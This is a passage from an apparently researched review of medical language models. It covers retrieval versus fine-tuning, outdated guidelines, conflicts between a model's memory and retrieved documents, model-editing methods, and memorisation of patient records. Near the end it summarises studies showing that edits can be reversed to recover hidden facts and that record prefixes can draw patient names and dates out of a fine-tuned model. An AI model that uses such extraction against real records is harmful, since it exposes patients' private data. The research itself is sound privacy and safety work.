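On questions about recent events, retrieval raised scores far more than training did, and models that had been trained further used the retrieved text less well than the original models did. Ovadia and colleagues ran a similar comparison on anatomy, which the models' original training data would have covered. With no worked examples in the prompt, retrieval added 3 to 13 points on anatomy, compared with 23 to 42 points on recent events. Continued pretraining on anatomy articles changed scores by less than four points.

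These models are now old, but a new drug or a changed dose is still more like a recent event than like anatomy. The main doubt is whether the search would work as well for patients' questions, which may not even name the drug. Each test question came from a particular passage and was specific enough to lead back to it.

Pingua, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Medical LLMs*, also found that retrieval beat fine-tuning, this time on health questions. They used five small models and MedQuAD, a set of 47,457 question-answer pairs from sources such as the US National Institutes of Health. They tested each model with fine-tuning on MedQuAD, with retrieval from it, and with both. On 75 test questions, Llama-3.1-8B did better with retrieval than with fine-tuning on all 14 measures. For Gemma-2-9B, the paper reports that retrieval did significantly better on four measures, but the fine-tuned model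 had the higher score on one of them.

All 14 measures compare the wording or meaning of a reply with a reference answer, so they share BERTScore's weaknesses in checking medical facts. The reference answers probably also came from MedQuAD, in which case the retrieval system could find the expected answer and copy it. Learning the answers through fine-tuning was harder, with only one pass through the data. Pingua and colleagues also give no scores on these measures for the original models without retrieval, so readers can't tell whether the models learned anything from fine-tuning.

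Medical and general models may do about equally well when given the right text. In Ha and colleagues' experiment on summarising medical studies, AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions 0.40 points higher than Gemma's on a five-point scale when both models worked from memory. When both received the studies' abstracts, neither the AI judges nor human experts found a significant difference. In Buskila's test, MedGemma kept a lead of four points when both models had retrieval, perhaps because the retrieved passages often didn't answer the question.

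### Medical models against their own base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong and Garg, 2024) measured what medical training adds by comparing seven medical language models with the general models their developers started from. Each prompt included three worked examples. The medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. The rest were ties.

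*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to ten models and to questions about patients' notes. On those questions, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons with their base models and lost 56.7%. Both studies chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits a medical model can put its base model at a disadvantage. When Jeong and colleagues gave both models the prompt that suited the medical one and ignored chance variation, medical training looked more useful than it was.

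Most of these medical models had learned from research papers. Clinical-Camel and the first version of Med42 had also learned from text in the form of conversations, and both did unusually well when tested without worked examples. Clinical-Camel beat its base model, Llama-2-70B, on seven of eight tests with patients' notes, and Med42 beat the same model on six. However, Llama-2-70B had never learned to follow instructions, so the conversations may mainly have taught the new models how to respond to a question. With three worked examples to show the expected form, Clinical-Camel won none of three tests and lost two, while Med42 still won two. These three tests left out the long notes on which both models had done best, so they don't show whether this explanation is right.

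Chen and colleagues argue that HuatuoGPT-II also got its medical knowledge mainly from documents, and that the answers to patients' questions taught it how to respond. In one experiment on 5% of their data, they replaced GPT-4's answers with answers from the weaker ChatGPT. The score on a Chinese medical exam fell only slightly, from 53.4% to 52.6%. This fits their earlier finding that extra documents helped on pharmacist exams while extra answers did not. None of these experiments isolates the effect of conversations with real doctors, but they suggest that dialogue training adds little factual knowledge.

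Newer medical models have a better record. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models and found that recent medical models, including MedGemma and Baichuan-M2, beat their general counterparts on almost every test. It left out older medical models as severely outdated. However, it generally used the same prompt for every model, a practice that Jeong and colleagues warned about.

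Training can also help a good deal when the base model was trained on little of the relevant text. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, continued the pretraining of general models on German medical text, then merged the results with other versions of the models. After this process, one model with seven billion weights won about 3.5 times as many comparisons against a model with 24 billion weights as it had before. But *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) cites earlier work in which further pretraining made models worse at predicting text, even in the field they were supposed to learn.

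### Why BianQue scored 4.5% on licensing exams

Chen and colleagues also tested Chinese medical models on 15 national licensing exams from 2012 to 2020, in both traditional Chinese and clinical medicine. These are some of the averages across the 15 exams:

| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DoctorGLM | Medical | 2.2% |
| BianQue-2 | Medical | 4.5% |
| BenTsao | Medical | 21.1% |
| HuatuoGPT | Medical | 28.9% |
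| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | General | 53.4% |
| GPT-4 | General | 58.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-II (7B) | Medical | 64.5% |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | General | 65.3% |

BianQue's score is too low to measure its medical knowledge. Guessing among four or five options would score 20% to 25%, but BianQue never scored above 9% on any exam. It probably replied to most questions with advice or a question of its own, as it was trained to do, without picking an option. Guessing on about a fifth of the questions and choosing no option on the rest would have produced roughly the same score.

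Chen and colleagues don't explain the low scores, but in another table they use a dash for models that could not follow the question and make a choice. Warner and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in newer models. Medical models were more likely than general ones to give the correct answer but ignore the required format, so the graders accepted an option's text as well as its letter. BianQue's score of 4.5% still shows that a model trained on dialogues may be hard to use for anything else, and its trouble with search queries in the MedicineQA test also suggests this.

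HuatuoGPT's 28.9% is only slightly better than guessing, and it too may have failed to choose an answer on some questions. Much of the improvement to 64.5% for HuatuoGPT-II probably came from a better base model rather than from training on documents. Chen and colleagues started from Baichuan2-7B, which was released after the first HuatuoGPT. The general chat version of Baichuan2-7B scored 53.4%, so the medical training may account for about 11 points.

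Even that may be an overestimate, because questions from old exams circulate online and can end up in training text. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues also used two pharmacist exams held on 21 October 2023, two weeks after they had stopped collecting data. HuatuoGPT-II averaged 47.6% on these exams and Baichuan2-7B-Chat averaged 43.4%, a lead of only 4.2 points.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

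Learning new facts can make a model answer wrongly about familiar ones, as the meltrapine example showed. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, the model learned the format of the answers during the first one or two passes through the data, and its accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set rose to 93%. That accuracy fell only later, as the model began to learn the unfamiliar facts. Brief training on dialogues may therefore do little harm to a model's knowledge, because it ends before the model learns many new facts.

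*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found a similar pattern with facts about individuals. As the model learned about the people in its training text, it also began to give confident false answers about people who were not in that text. Fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged its recall of facts about the earlier ones, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old facts into the new training text only partly prevented the damage.

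New names seem to be especially hard for models to learn through fine-tuning. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model answered up to 80% of questions correctly when they resembled its training examples. When the training text introduced something new with an uncommon name, the model recalled none of the facts about it. About 40% of its answers contained extra information from its original training. A newly approved drug has an uncommon name, so a model that relies on fine-tuning alone could write fluently about the drug from unrelated knowledge. ChatDoctor avoided this problem with Daybue by looking up the drug.

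### Leading general models with and without retrieval

Larger general models have much more medical knowledge than the small models in most of these experiments. Warner and colleagues ranked models by how often they beat others across many medical tests. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on questions with checkable answers, and GPT-5.2 came first on open-ended ones. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, came eighth and third, respectively. Newer general models have since replaced both leaders. Leading models already do very well on the older tests of medical recall, so retrieval can add little on such questions.

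Retrieval can still help a strong model with details, as it helped GPT-5.2 in Xiong and colleagues' test on US drug labels. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, a review of 35 studies by Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), found the largest gains with small, authoritative collections. In one study, a single European guideline on acute heart disease raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy from 78.9% to 94.7% and ChatGPT-4o's from 71.1% to 92.1%. All four percentages fit a test of 38 questions, which would make the gains six and eight questions.

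Searching a huge collection can make a model less accurate. In another study in the review, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less accurate on 2,000 hospital cases when it retrieved from 30 million abstracts of medical papers than when it used no retrieval. Many of the abstracts must have been irrelevant to any given patient.

Patel and colleagues suggest that models which reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek R1, gain little or nothing from retrieval. They base this on a study of radiation oncology, but DeepSeek R1 gained 16 points from retrieval in the heart-disease study. A more likely explanation is that reasoning can replace retrieval only when the model already has the necessary facts. The review found fine-tuning most useful for narrow tasks with many labelled examples, such as spotting new strokes in radiology reports, where the model has to sort cases rather than recall facts.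 The reviewers judged 25 of the 35 studies to be at high risk of bias, often because nobody had tested the system on data from elsewhere.

Clinicians' own questions are a more realistic test than exams. In additional analyses from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts rated OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians that draws on medical literature, more accurate than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its lead in source quality was nearly twice its lead in accuracy. The products also differ in their models and instructions, so the ratings can't show how much of the accuracy came from retrieval.

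## How models repeat medical findings that have been overturned

Exam questions mostly cover settled medicine, so they can't show whether a model still gives advice that doctors have dropped. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested this with systematic reviews, which collect and weigh the studies on one question. Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in such reviews, updates many of them as new studies appear, so successive versions record how the answer changed.

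### Questions whose answers changed

Vladika and colleagues collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three answers: supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting MedRevQA dataset has 16,501 questions. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked a sample of 100 and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the answers correct.

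Most of the reviews (12,122) had never been updated. The other 4,379 were successive versions of reviews on 1,535 questions, and the answer had changed for 512 of these questions. These 512 make up a second dataset, MedChangeQA, and the annotators checked every answer in it. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite answer, so in many cases the new studies settled an open question rather than overturning an earlier finding.

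One of the 512 questions is whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature or very small babies. The 2014 Cochrane review concluded that they do, and that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice". The 2023 version rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for more large trials. The right answer therefore changed from "supported" to "not enough information". Mistral 24B, a model released in January 2025, answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review. A doctor who looked up this citation would find a real review that backs the answer, and might not notice that a newer version exists.

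Vladika and colleagues asked eight models the questions without giving them any evidence. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the three possible answers. The last column shows how often each model gave the old answer to a question whose answer had changed.

| Model | All questions | Changed questions, scored against old answers | Changed questions, scored against latest answers | Gave old answer |
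|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.7 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (medical) | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 40.9 | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

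Six of the eight models matched the old answers slightly better than the latest ones, which Vladika and colleagues take as a sign that the models had memorised outdated knowledge. However, picking one of the three answers at random would score about 33 and give the old answer a third of the time, and most of the models are close to both figures. The table is better evidence that the models did not know the answers than that they preferred the old ones.

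On the full dataset, the average score of five models was lower in every year after 2016 than in any year before. The models' training text ended in 2023, so a lack of recent text can explain a drop in the last year or two but not one that starts in 2017. Newer reviews may also address harder questions, which would lower the scores even if the models had not memorised old findings.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found clearer signs of outdated advice. They wrote 721 questions about clinical guidelines that had changed. Each question offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible wrong ones and "I don't know". GPT-5 picked the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time, more than five times as often as the two wrong ones combined (2.9%). Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller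 model, picked the current recommendation 54.9% of the time, the outdated one 25.3% and the two wrong ones 14.0% in total. Here too, accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training text ended.

The models also did poorly at identifying when a recommendation applied. Guan and colleagues prompted the models to agree or disagree with the old and new versions as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old version to the new one at about the right year in fewer than 4% of cases.

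### Why old claims persist in the weights

Older findings appear in more documents. Most developers don't publish their training text, but the developers of OLMo 2 do. Vladika and colleagues searched that text, about three trillion tokens, for the title of every review in their dataset. The average number of matches fell almost steadily from older to newer reviews, since older reviews have had longer to spread across the web. The model therefore had more opportunities to learn the older findings, though the search doesn't trace any particular answer to a particular document.

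The training formula turns such counts into probabilities. Suppose 100 training documents contain the words "the maximum daily dose of meltrapine is", followed by "40 mg" in 90 old documents and by "20 mg" in 10 new ones. If p is the probability that the model gives to 40, and 20 gets the rest, these documents add

−90 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p)

to the total that training tries to minimise. The expression is smallest at p = 0.9. A perfectly trained model would thus give the withdrawn dose nine times out of ten, even though it had also learned the new one.

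The model can only separate the two doses if the surrounding words differ, for example because the newer documents mention a year. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four open models sometimes preferred the older fact but could produce the newer one when the prompt contained a cue about time. This happened for 4% to 10% of the facts whose newer version the model could produce.

Training text seldom marks a claim as superseded. An article from 2014 can't cite a 2023 review that overturned its claim, and later articles often repeat the claim anyway. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing a scientific myth. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. Even retraction may change little. *Post retraction citations in context* includes a 2010 paper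 on a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, which the journal *Cell* retracted in 2014. Most of the 33 citations from 2015 and 2016 that the researchers could analyse were positive. Training a model on such articles exposes it to the discredited claim again, with a more recent date.

Undated dialogue collections make the problem worse. *MedDialog* (2020) contains consultations from 2008 to 2020, taken from HealthCareMagic and iCliniq, the websites that supplied ChatDoctor's training and test conversations. If ChatDoctor's training file covers a similar period, it mixes more than a decade of advice. The replies in that file are undated, so the model can't learn that one from 2019 is newer than one from 2009. To remove outdated advice, the developer would have to work from a list of changed recommendations, search the replies for each topic and have a clinician read the matches.

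### When the collection still holds the old document

Vladika and colleagues suggest several remedies. Some change the model's weights, such as model editing, continued training and "unlearning", which tries to remove a fact. The other main remedy is retrieval, with search results filtered and ranked by date and quality. They tested a simple version of retrieval on the 512 changed questions by giving five models the first abstract that PubMed, a database of medical papers, returned for each question. Scores rose by 3 to 16 points, but the highest was only 42.2. The search did not select for the newest version of a review, so some of the abstracts may have been out of date.

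A model can do worse with an outdated document than with none. Ahmed and colleagues took 83 medical questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly from memory and asked each one again with one outdated document. The model got 74 wrong. Prompts that told a model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge roughly doubled the share of correct answers that the document overturned, to 75% for a small Qwen model and 66% for a small Llama model. Developers use such instructions to stop a model from answering from memory, which helps only if the document collection is current.

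The documents in this experiment contained little more than a year and a recommended approach. A full guideline might contain more signs that it is out of date, but models sometimes identified a document as superseded and followed it anyway.

Ranking newer documents higher helps a little. Ahmed and colleagues built sets of one current and two outdated documents and ranked the documents in each set by both relevance and date. When the dates were accurate, this reduced the share of answers that repeated overturned findings by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. Without dates the benefit was small, and wrong dates could move an outdated document to the top.

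In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement among real papers. They took patient questions about 1,476 medicines from Australian leaflets and had five models answer them using abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. They report that word overlap with the leaflets fell by 18.2% on average when the models got the most contradictory abstracts instead of the most relevant ones, but the scores in their table imply a fall of about 12%. Most of that fall also occurred when the models got the least contradictory abstracts, so that part was probably due to the abstracts being less relevant. Word overlap is also a poor measure of medical accuracy, and the experiment provides little evidence of how much harm the contradictions did.

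### When the model has the current document

The opposite failure occurs when the search finds the current document but the model answers from memory. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both failures with 1,294 questions on six subjects. The 249 questions on drug doses came from UpToDate, a reference website for clinicians. Six models answered each question from memory, then with the correct page, and then with copies of the page in which the dose ranged from a tenth of the true figure to ten times that figure.

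One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The page gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. Its answer then depended on the figure in the document:

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The model ignored the absurd doses but accepted a plausible wrong one. In general, the further a document's figure was from a model's own answer, the less likely the model was to follow the document. This tendency offers some protection against a misplaced decimal point, but much less against an outdated dose, which is usually plausible because doctors once prescribed it.

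Across all six subjects, when the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, the models relied on memory in only 4% to 7% of cases. When the memory was right and the document was wrong, they followed the document in 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of cases. This fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that models nearly always followed current documents, and it suggests that old documents left in a collection are a bigger danger than models reverting to memory.

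Even so, the models did not always get the dose right with the correct page in front of them:

| Model | Correct doses from memory | Correct doses with the correct page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 53.4% | 77.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3 | 31.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21.3% | 73.5% |

Across the six subjects, the models often gave a figure that matched neither the document nor their memory, so many of the remaining errors may have come from misreading the document. Adding four similar documents made the results worse, with accuracy on doses falling from 82.7% to 71.9% for Claude Opus and from 86.3% to 81.9% for GPT-4o.

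Models were more likely to keep an answer from memory if they had given it a high probability. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models and found a related tendency. The models generally favoured memorised answers more often on topics that were common in their training text, though the effect varied between models. A famous old recommendation may therefore be harder to correct than an obscure one.

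Wu and colleagues tried to use these probabilities to decide which answer to trust. Their program compared the model's confidence with and without the document, after adjusting for the tendency of models to be more confident when given one. Among cases in which either the document or the model's memory was right, this reduced the rate at which GPT-4o replaced a right answer with one from a wrong document from 30.4% to 10.7%, but raised the rate at which it kept a wrong answer despite a correct document from 2.1% to 8.5%. If a hospital had just corrected a dose in its documents, the second kind of error could lead the model to keep giving the old dose.

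*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reused the ClashEval questions to compare several ways of settling conflicts between a model's memory and a retrieved document. One method gives the document more influence the more the two differ. It had the second-highest score when the documents were correct, but did worse than ordinary retrieval when they had been altered. The ranking of the methods depended on how many documents were wrong, so developers can't choose well among them without knowing how many are wrong in their own collection.

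A model can also accept a new recommendation without rejecting the old one. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 195 recommendations on HIV and diabetes. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only about 40% of the outdated advice. Retrieving the current guideline made two small models worse at rejecting outdated advice, while combining retrieval with training that rewarded the current advice worked best. The "outdated" advice was invented for the test, so the results show how readily a model agrees with a plausible suggestion more than what it remembers of old medicine.

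### Following only part of an update

Newer models usually recognise that a recommendation has changed but often apply the change incompletely. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5 judged the answers. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6% of cases, but it included everything that mattered in the revision in only 77.9%. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%.

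Two clinicians checked 300 answers and found a similar pattern. They judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those clinically wrong. For instance, an answer might recommend the new treatment but leave out which patients should not get it.

Outdated content was a fairly small part of the problem. It remained in only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers, and some of it may have come from the old recommendation in the prompt rather than from the model's weights. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence lowered this share to 4.3% but did not significantly increase the share of complete answers. Zeng and colleagues supplied the right guideline every time, so a real system, which has to find the guideline first, would also make search errors.

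Search tools did not reliably help in Guan and colleagues' test either. One set of tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points, while another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure, the search returned the right guideline along with other web pages, and the model answered wrongly. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to the conflict between the sources.

### Maintaining a collection

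Each document in a medical collection, like the meltrapine record, needs the dates between which its advice applies as well as a publication date. Ahmed and colleagues also recommend recording which document replaces which, so that the software can exclude the old version from ordinary searches. The operator should archive the old version rather than destroy it, because a reviewer may need it to judge a decision from 2019.

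Some documents go out of date without being replaced. Some of the 12,122 Cochrane reviews with no later version are more than 20 years old, and the lack of an update doesn't prove that their conclusions still hold. Such documents need a scheduled date for their next check.

Other documents disagree because experts disagree, and removing one of them would hide the dispute. *ARCagent* (2026), a system for clinical questions, keeps a register of known conflicts between guidelines. If a question involves one of these conflicts and the retrieved passages disagree, the program instructs the model to present both positions and attribute each to its source.

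Software can't do all of this maintenance. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to automatically save the official web pages behind their 87 medical examples, 48 of the pages blocked the attempt or were unavailable. Deciding what to withdraw also takes clinical judgement. Of Zeng and colleagues' 1,709 revisions, only 148 replaced or removed a recommendation. Many of the others changed a threshold, a dose or the patient group, and 541 added something new. Much of an older guideline may therefore still be valid after an update.

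A named person should therefore be responsible for each part of the collection, with the authority to withdraw documents. For meltrapine, this could be a hospital pharmacist who receives the regulator's safety notices. After updating the collection, the pharmacist would ask the system about the dose in several wordings to check that 40 mg no longer appears in its answers.

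## Correcting or deleting one item inside a model

When a recommendation changes, the pharmacist in charge of a document collection can withdraw the old document. A model's weights contain no document to withdraw, so developers can use model editing to try to change the single fact. But correcting an answer doesn't necessarily delete what the model learned, and patients who want their records removed need deletion.

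### How an edit works

The editor chooses a question and the answer the model should give, such as "What is the maximum daily dose of meltrapine?" and "20 mg". An editing program then changes some of the weights, or adds new ones, until the model gives that answer. Finally, the editor tests the model on the edited question, on related questions such as "May a patient take two 20 mg tablets a day?", and on unrelated questions, whose answers should stay the same.

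Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a method called ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To locate a fact, they disrupted a model's processing of a name, then restored one part of the calculation at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The decisive steps were mostly in feedforward layers in the middle of the model, while it processed the name.

ROME then rewrites the weights of one such layer. Let W be those weights, k the list of numbers that enters the layer when the model reads "meltrapine", and v the output that would lead to "20 mg". In simplified form, the new weights are

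W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

With these weights, the input k produces exactly v. But the edit also shifts the layer's output for another drug, whose input is m, by

(v − Wk) × (m·k) / (k·k)

If the two inputs have nothing in common, m·k is zero and the other drug's output stays the same. If m·k is 0.9 times k·k, perhaps because the names are alike, the other drug's output shifts by 90% of the correction meant for meltrapine. ROME's full formula uses statistics on the layer's usual inputs to reduce these side effects, but does not eliminate them.

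Later methods vary this approach. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can make many edits at once. AlphaEdit only allows changes that leave the layer's output the same for a large sample of existing knowledge. AnyEdit splits a long text into chunks and edits them into the model one at a time. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and stores corrections in an added memory, applying one only when a question closely resembles a stored question.

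### MedEditBench tests edits on exam questions

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, compared these six methods on the MedEditBench test. They started with medical exam questions that came with written explanations, and kept those that the model to be edited got wrong from memory but right with the explanation in its prompt. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote questions applying the facts in the explanations to new clinical situations, to test generalisation, and questions on other topics, to test retention. The researchers kept only the generalisation questions that the model to be edited got wrong and the retention questions that it got right, so before any edit it scored 0% on the exam questions and on generalisation, and 100% on retention.

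These results are for Llama-3.1-8B on one of the two question sets, when the editors gave it only the correct answer to learn. Efficacy is the score on the edited questions.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| AnyEdit | 36.6% | 25.5% | 78.9% |
| GRACE | 36.0% | 29.2% | 80.7% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
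| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |

Every method corrected the model's answers to fewer than half of the questions, although reported success rates in earlier tests on general facts were over 90%. The weakest results may not reflect any learning, because the questions have four options and an edit that only scrambled the model's choices would raise its score from 0% to about 25%. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 160 questions, so a gap of a few points between two methods could easily be chance. Each row describes the effect of single edits, and long sequences of edits can do much more damage.

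The text that the model has to learn also affects the results. Chen and colleagues tried three kinds: the bare answer, the written explanation, and a rationale (a step-by-step argument that the model itself wrote from the explanation). LoRA's efficacy was 46.6% with the answer, 54.7% with the explanation and 66.5% with the rationale. AlphaEdit's was 43.9%, 54.7% and 58.4%. Using the rationale instead of the answer improved generalisation less, from 41.6% to 50.3% for LoRA and from 31.2% to 36.6% for AlphaEdit, and AlphaEdit's retention fell by almost eight points. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, also found that format matters when fine-tuning on the same cancer-guideline updates with the same training budget.

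The model can write a good rationale only if its prompt contains a correct explanation. A hospital that edits its model this way must therefore already have the up-to-date document, which a retrieval system could show to the doctor instead.

Bare answers seem to fail partly because the model's old reasoning survives the edit. In one case, after MEMIT was used to change an answer from "amalgam" to "gold", the model still gave reasons for amalgam and contradicted itself. With bare answers, AlphaEdit and ROME also scored higher when the model had to answer immediately than when it wrote out its reasoning first, as in the results above. AlphaEdit's efficacy rose from 43.9% to 62.3%, and ROME's from 32.7% to 52.8%. LoRA did better with reasoning. A reviewer who only asks the edited model for the dose of meltrapine might therefore see "20 mg" and miss that it returns to 40 mg when it works through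 a patient's case.

Editing one fact can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *MedMKEB*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited models that answer questions about medical images. After fine-tuning, the model LLaVA gave the new answer to 97.5% of the edited questions, but it correctly answered only 48.0% of questions that required reasoning from the new fact. It kept its original answer to 18.8% of unrelated questions about other images. The editing method MEND raised this to 91.8% but did no better on the reasoning questions.

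### MedREK keeps the corrections outside the weights

*MedREK* (Xia, Lin and colleagues, 2025) stores each correction as an entry in an added memory and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The entry's key is a vector for the fact's subject and relation, such as a disease and "is treated with". Its value is a short series of vectors made from the whole fact. When a question arrives, the program finds the entry whose key is most similar to it. If the similarity exceeds a learned threshold, the program puts that entry's value in front of the question. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

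The test corrections are deliberately false. For example, multiple carboxylase deficiency is treated with biotin, but the edit changes the answer to thiamine. This makes it easy to tell whether an answer came from the edit. However, a real correction replaces a wrong answer with a right one, which may be easier or harder for a model to learn.

Xia and colleagues made between one and 100 edits at a time. These are some of their results for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a later model in the HuatuoGPT series, on their MedVersa questions:

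| Method | Number of edits | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 1 | 62.3% | 44.4% | 98.8% |
| MEMIT | 100 | 55.7% | 45.2% | 79.5% |
| RECIPE (older added memory) | 1 | 51.5% | 51.5% | 99.0% |
| RECIPE | 100 | 51.5% | 51.4% | 79.6% |
| MedREK | 1 | 69.5% | 63.4% | 100% |
| MedREK | 100 | 69.5% | 63.3% | 99.1% |

MedREK did almost as well with 100 edits as with one, while both MEMIT and RECIPE changed about a fifth of the unrelated answers. RECIPE also uses an added memory, so leaving the model's weights unchanged isn't enough to protect other answers. The program also has to pick the right entry, or none if no entry applies. When asked which drug interacts with clofedanol, RECIPE retrieved an entry about camostat. Such errors become more likely as the memory fills with similar questions.

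MedREK largely solved this problem. In another test with 100 edits, using the medical model Meditron-7B, it found the right entry for 99.7% of the edited questions, but the model gave the new answer only 78.0% of the time. So in roughly a fifth of cases, the model received the right correction and still didn't give the right answer, which also happens when models read ordinary documents. For three groups of unrelated questions, MedREK wrongly retrieved an entry 5% to 7% of the time, though this seldom changed the answer.

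Researchers disagree about whether methods like MedREK count as editing. Xia and colleagues call MedREK "retrieval-based editing", while Chen and colleagues left most retrieval methods out of MedEditBench because they don't change the knowledge stored in the model. For a hospital's purposes, MedREK is retrieval. It searches a collection when a user asks a question, much as BenTsao looks up a disease and an attribute, and the old fact stays in the weights. An operator can log which entry the program used, date each entry, and remove one without changing the others.

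The memory still differs from a medicine database in two ways. The model receives vectors, which a reviewer can't read, so the operator has to keep the original sentence and its source beside each entry. The memory also holds only corrections, so most answers still come from the weights and have no traceable source.

### An edit can leave the old answer in place

Editing a model's weights doesn't necessarily erase the old fact. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the original answers from models edited with ROME, without using the old weights or any information about the edit. Singular value decomposition splits a layer's weights into a sum of simple components, ordered by size. ROME's change is a single component of this kind and tends to be large, so removing the largest few components can remove the edit and bring back the old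 answer.

In Llama 3, removing 15 components restored the original answer in 80.0% of cases. The best results were 94.5% for the older GPT2-XL and 62.9% for Qwen2.5. The test compared only the first token of each answer, so the rest of a restored answer may have differed from the original. Even so, a developer who edits a model to hide information can't assume that the information is gone.

In the same study, a program trained on 600 examples of edits could recover the new answer from the edited weights alone in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. An auditor might use such a program to investigate an undocumented edit, but if the developer has kept the old weights, comparing them with the new ones is much simpler.

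### Patient text that models memorise

Clinical records contain facts about individual patients, and a model can learn these along with the medicine. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), a different team from ChatDoctor's, measured how often this happens in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-Instruct-8B to diagnose diseases, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, and left the names and dates in to see what the model would repeat. The training raised the share of cases in which the model's first diagnosis was right from 48.6% to 54.8%.

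The model was then given the beginning of each training record, and its continuation was compared with the real text. It reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the rest in 2.3% of cases when given the first 50 tokens of a record, and in 28.2% when given the first 500. The original model, which had not been trained on the records, did so in 7.2% of cases when given 500 tokens, so some of the matches must be standard phrases or repetitions of text in the prompt.

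Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifying items from the records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may belong to doctors, as in the paper's example. Someone would need the beginning of a patient's record to extract this text, but the researchers did not try more determined attacks.

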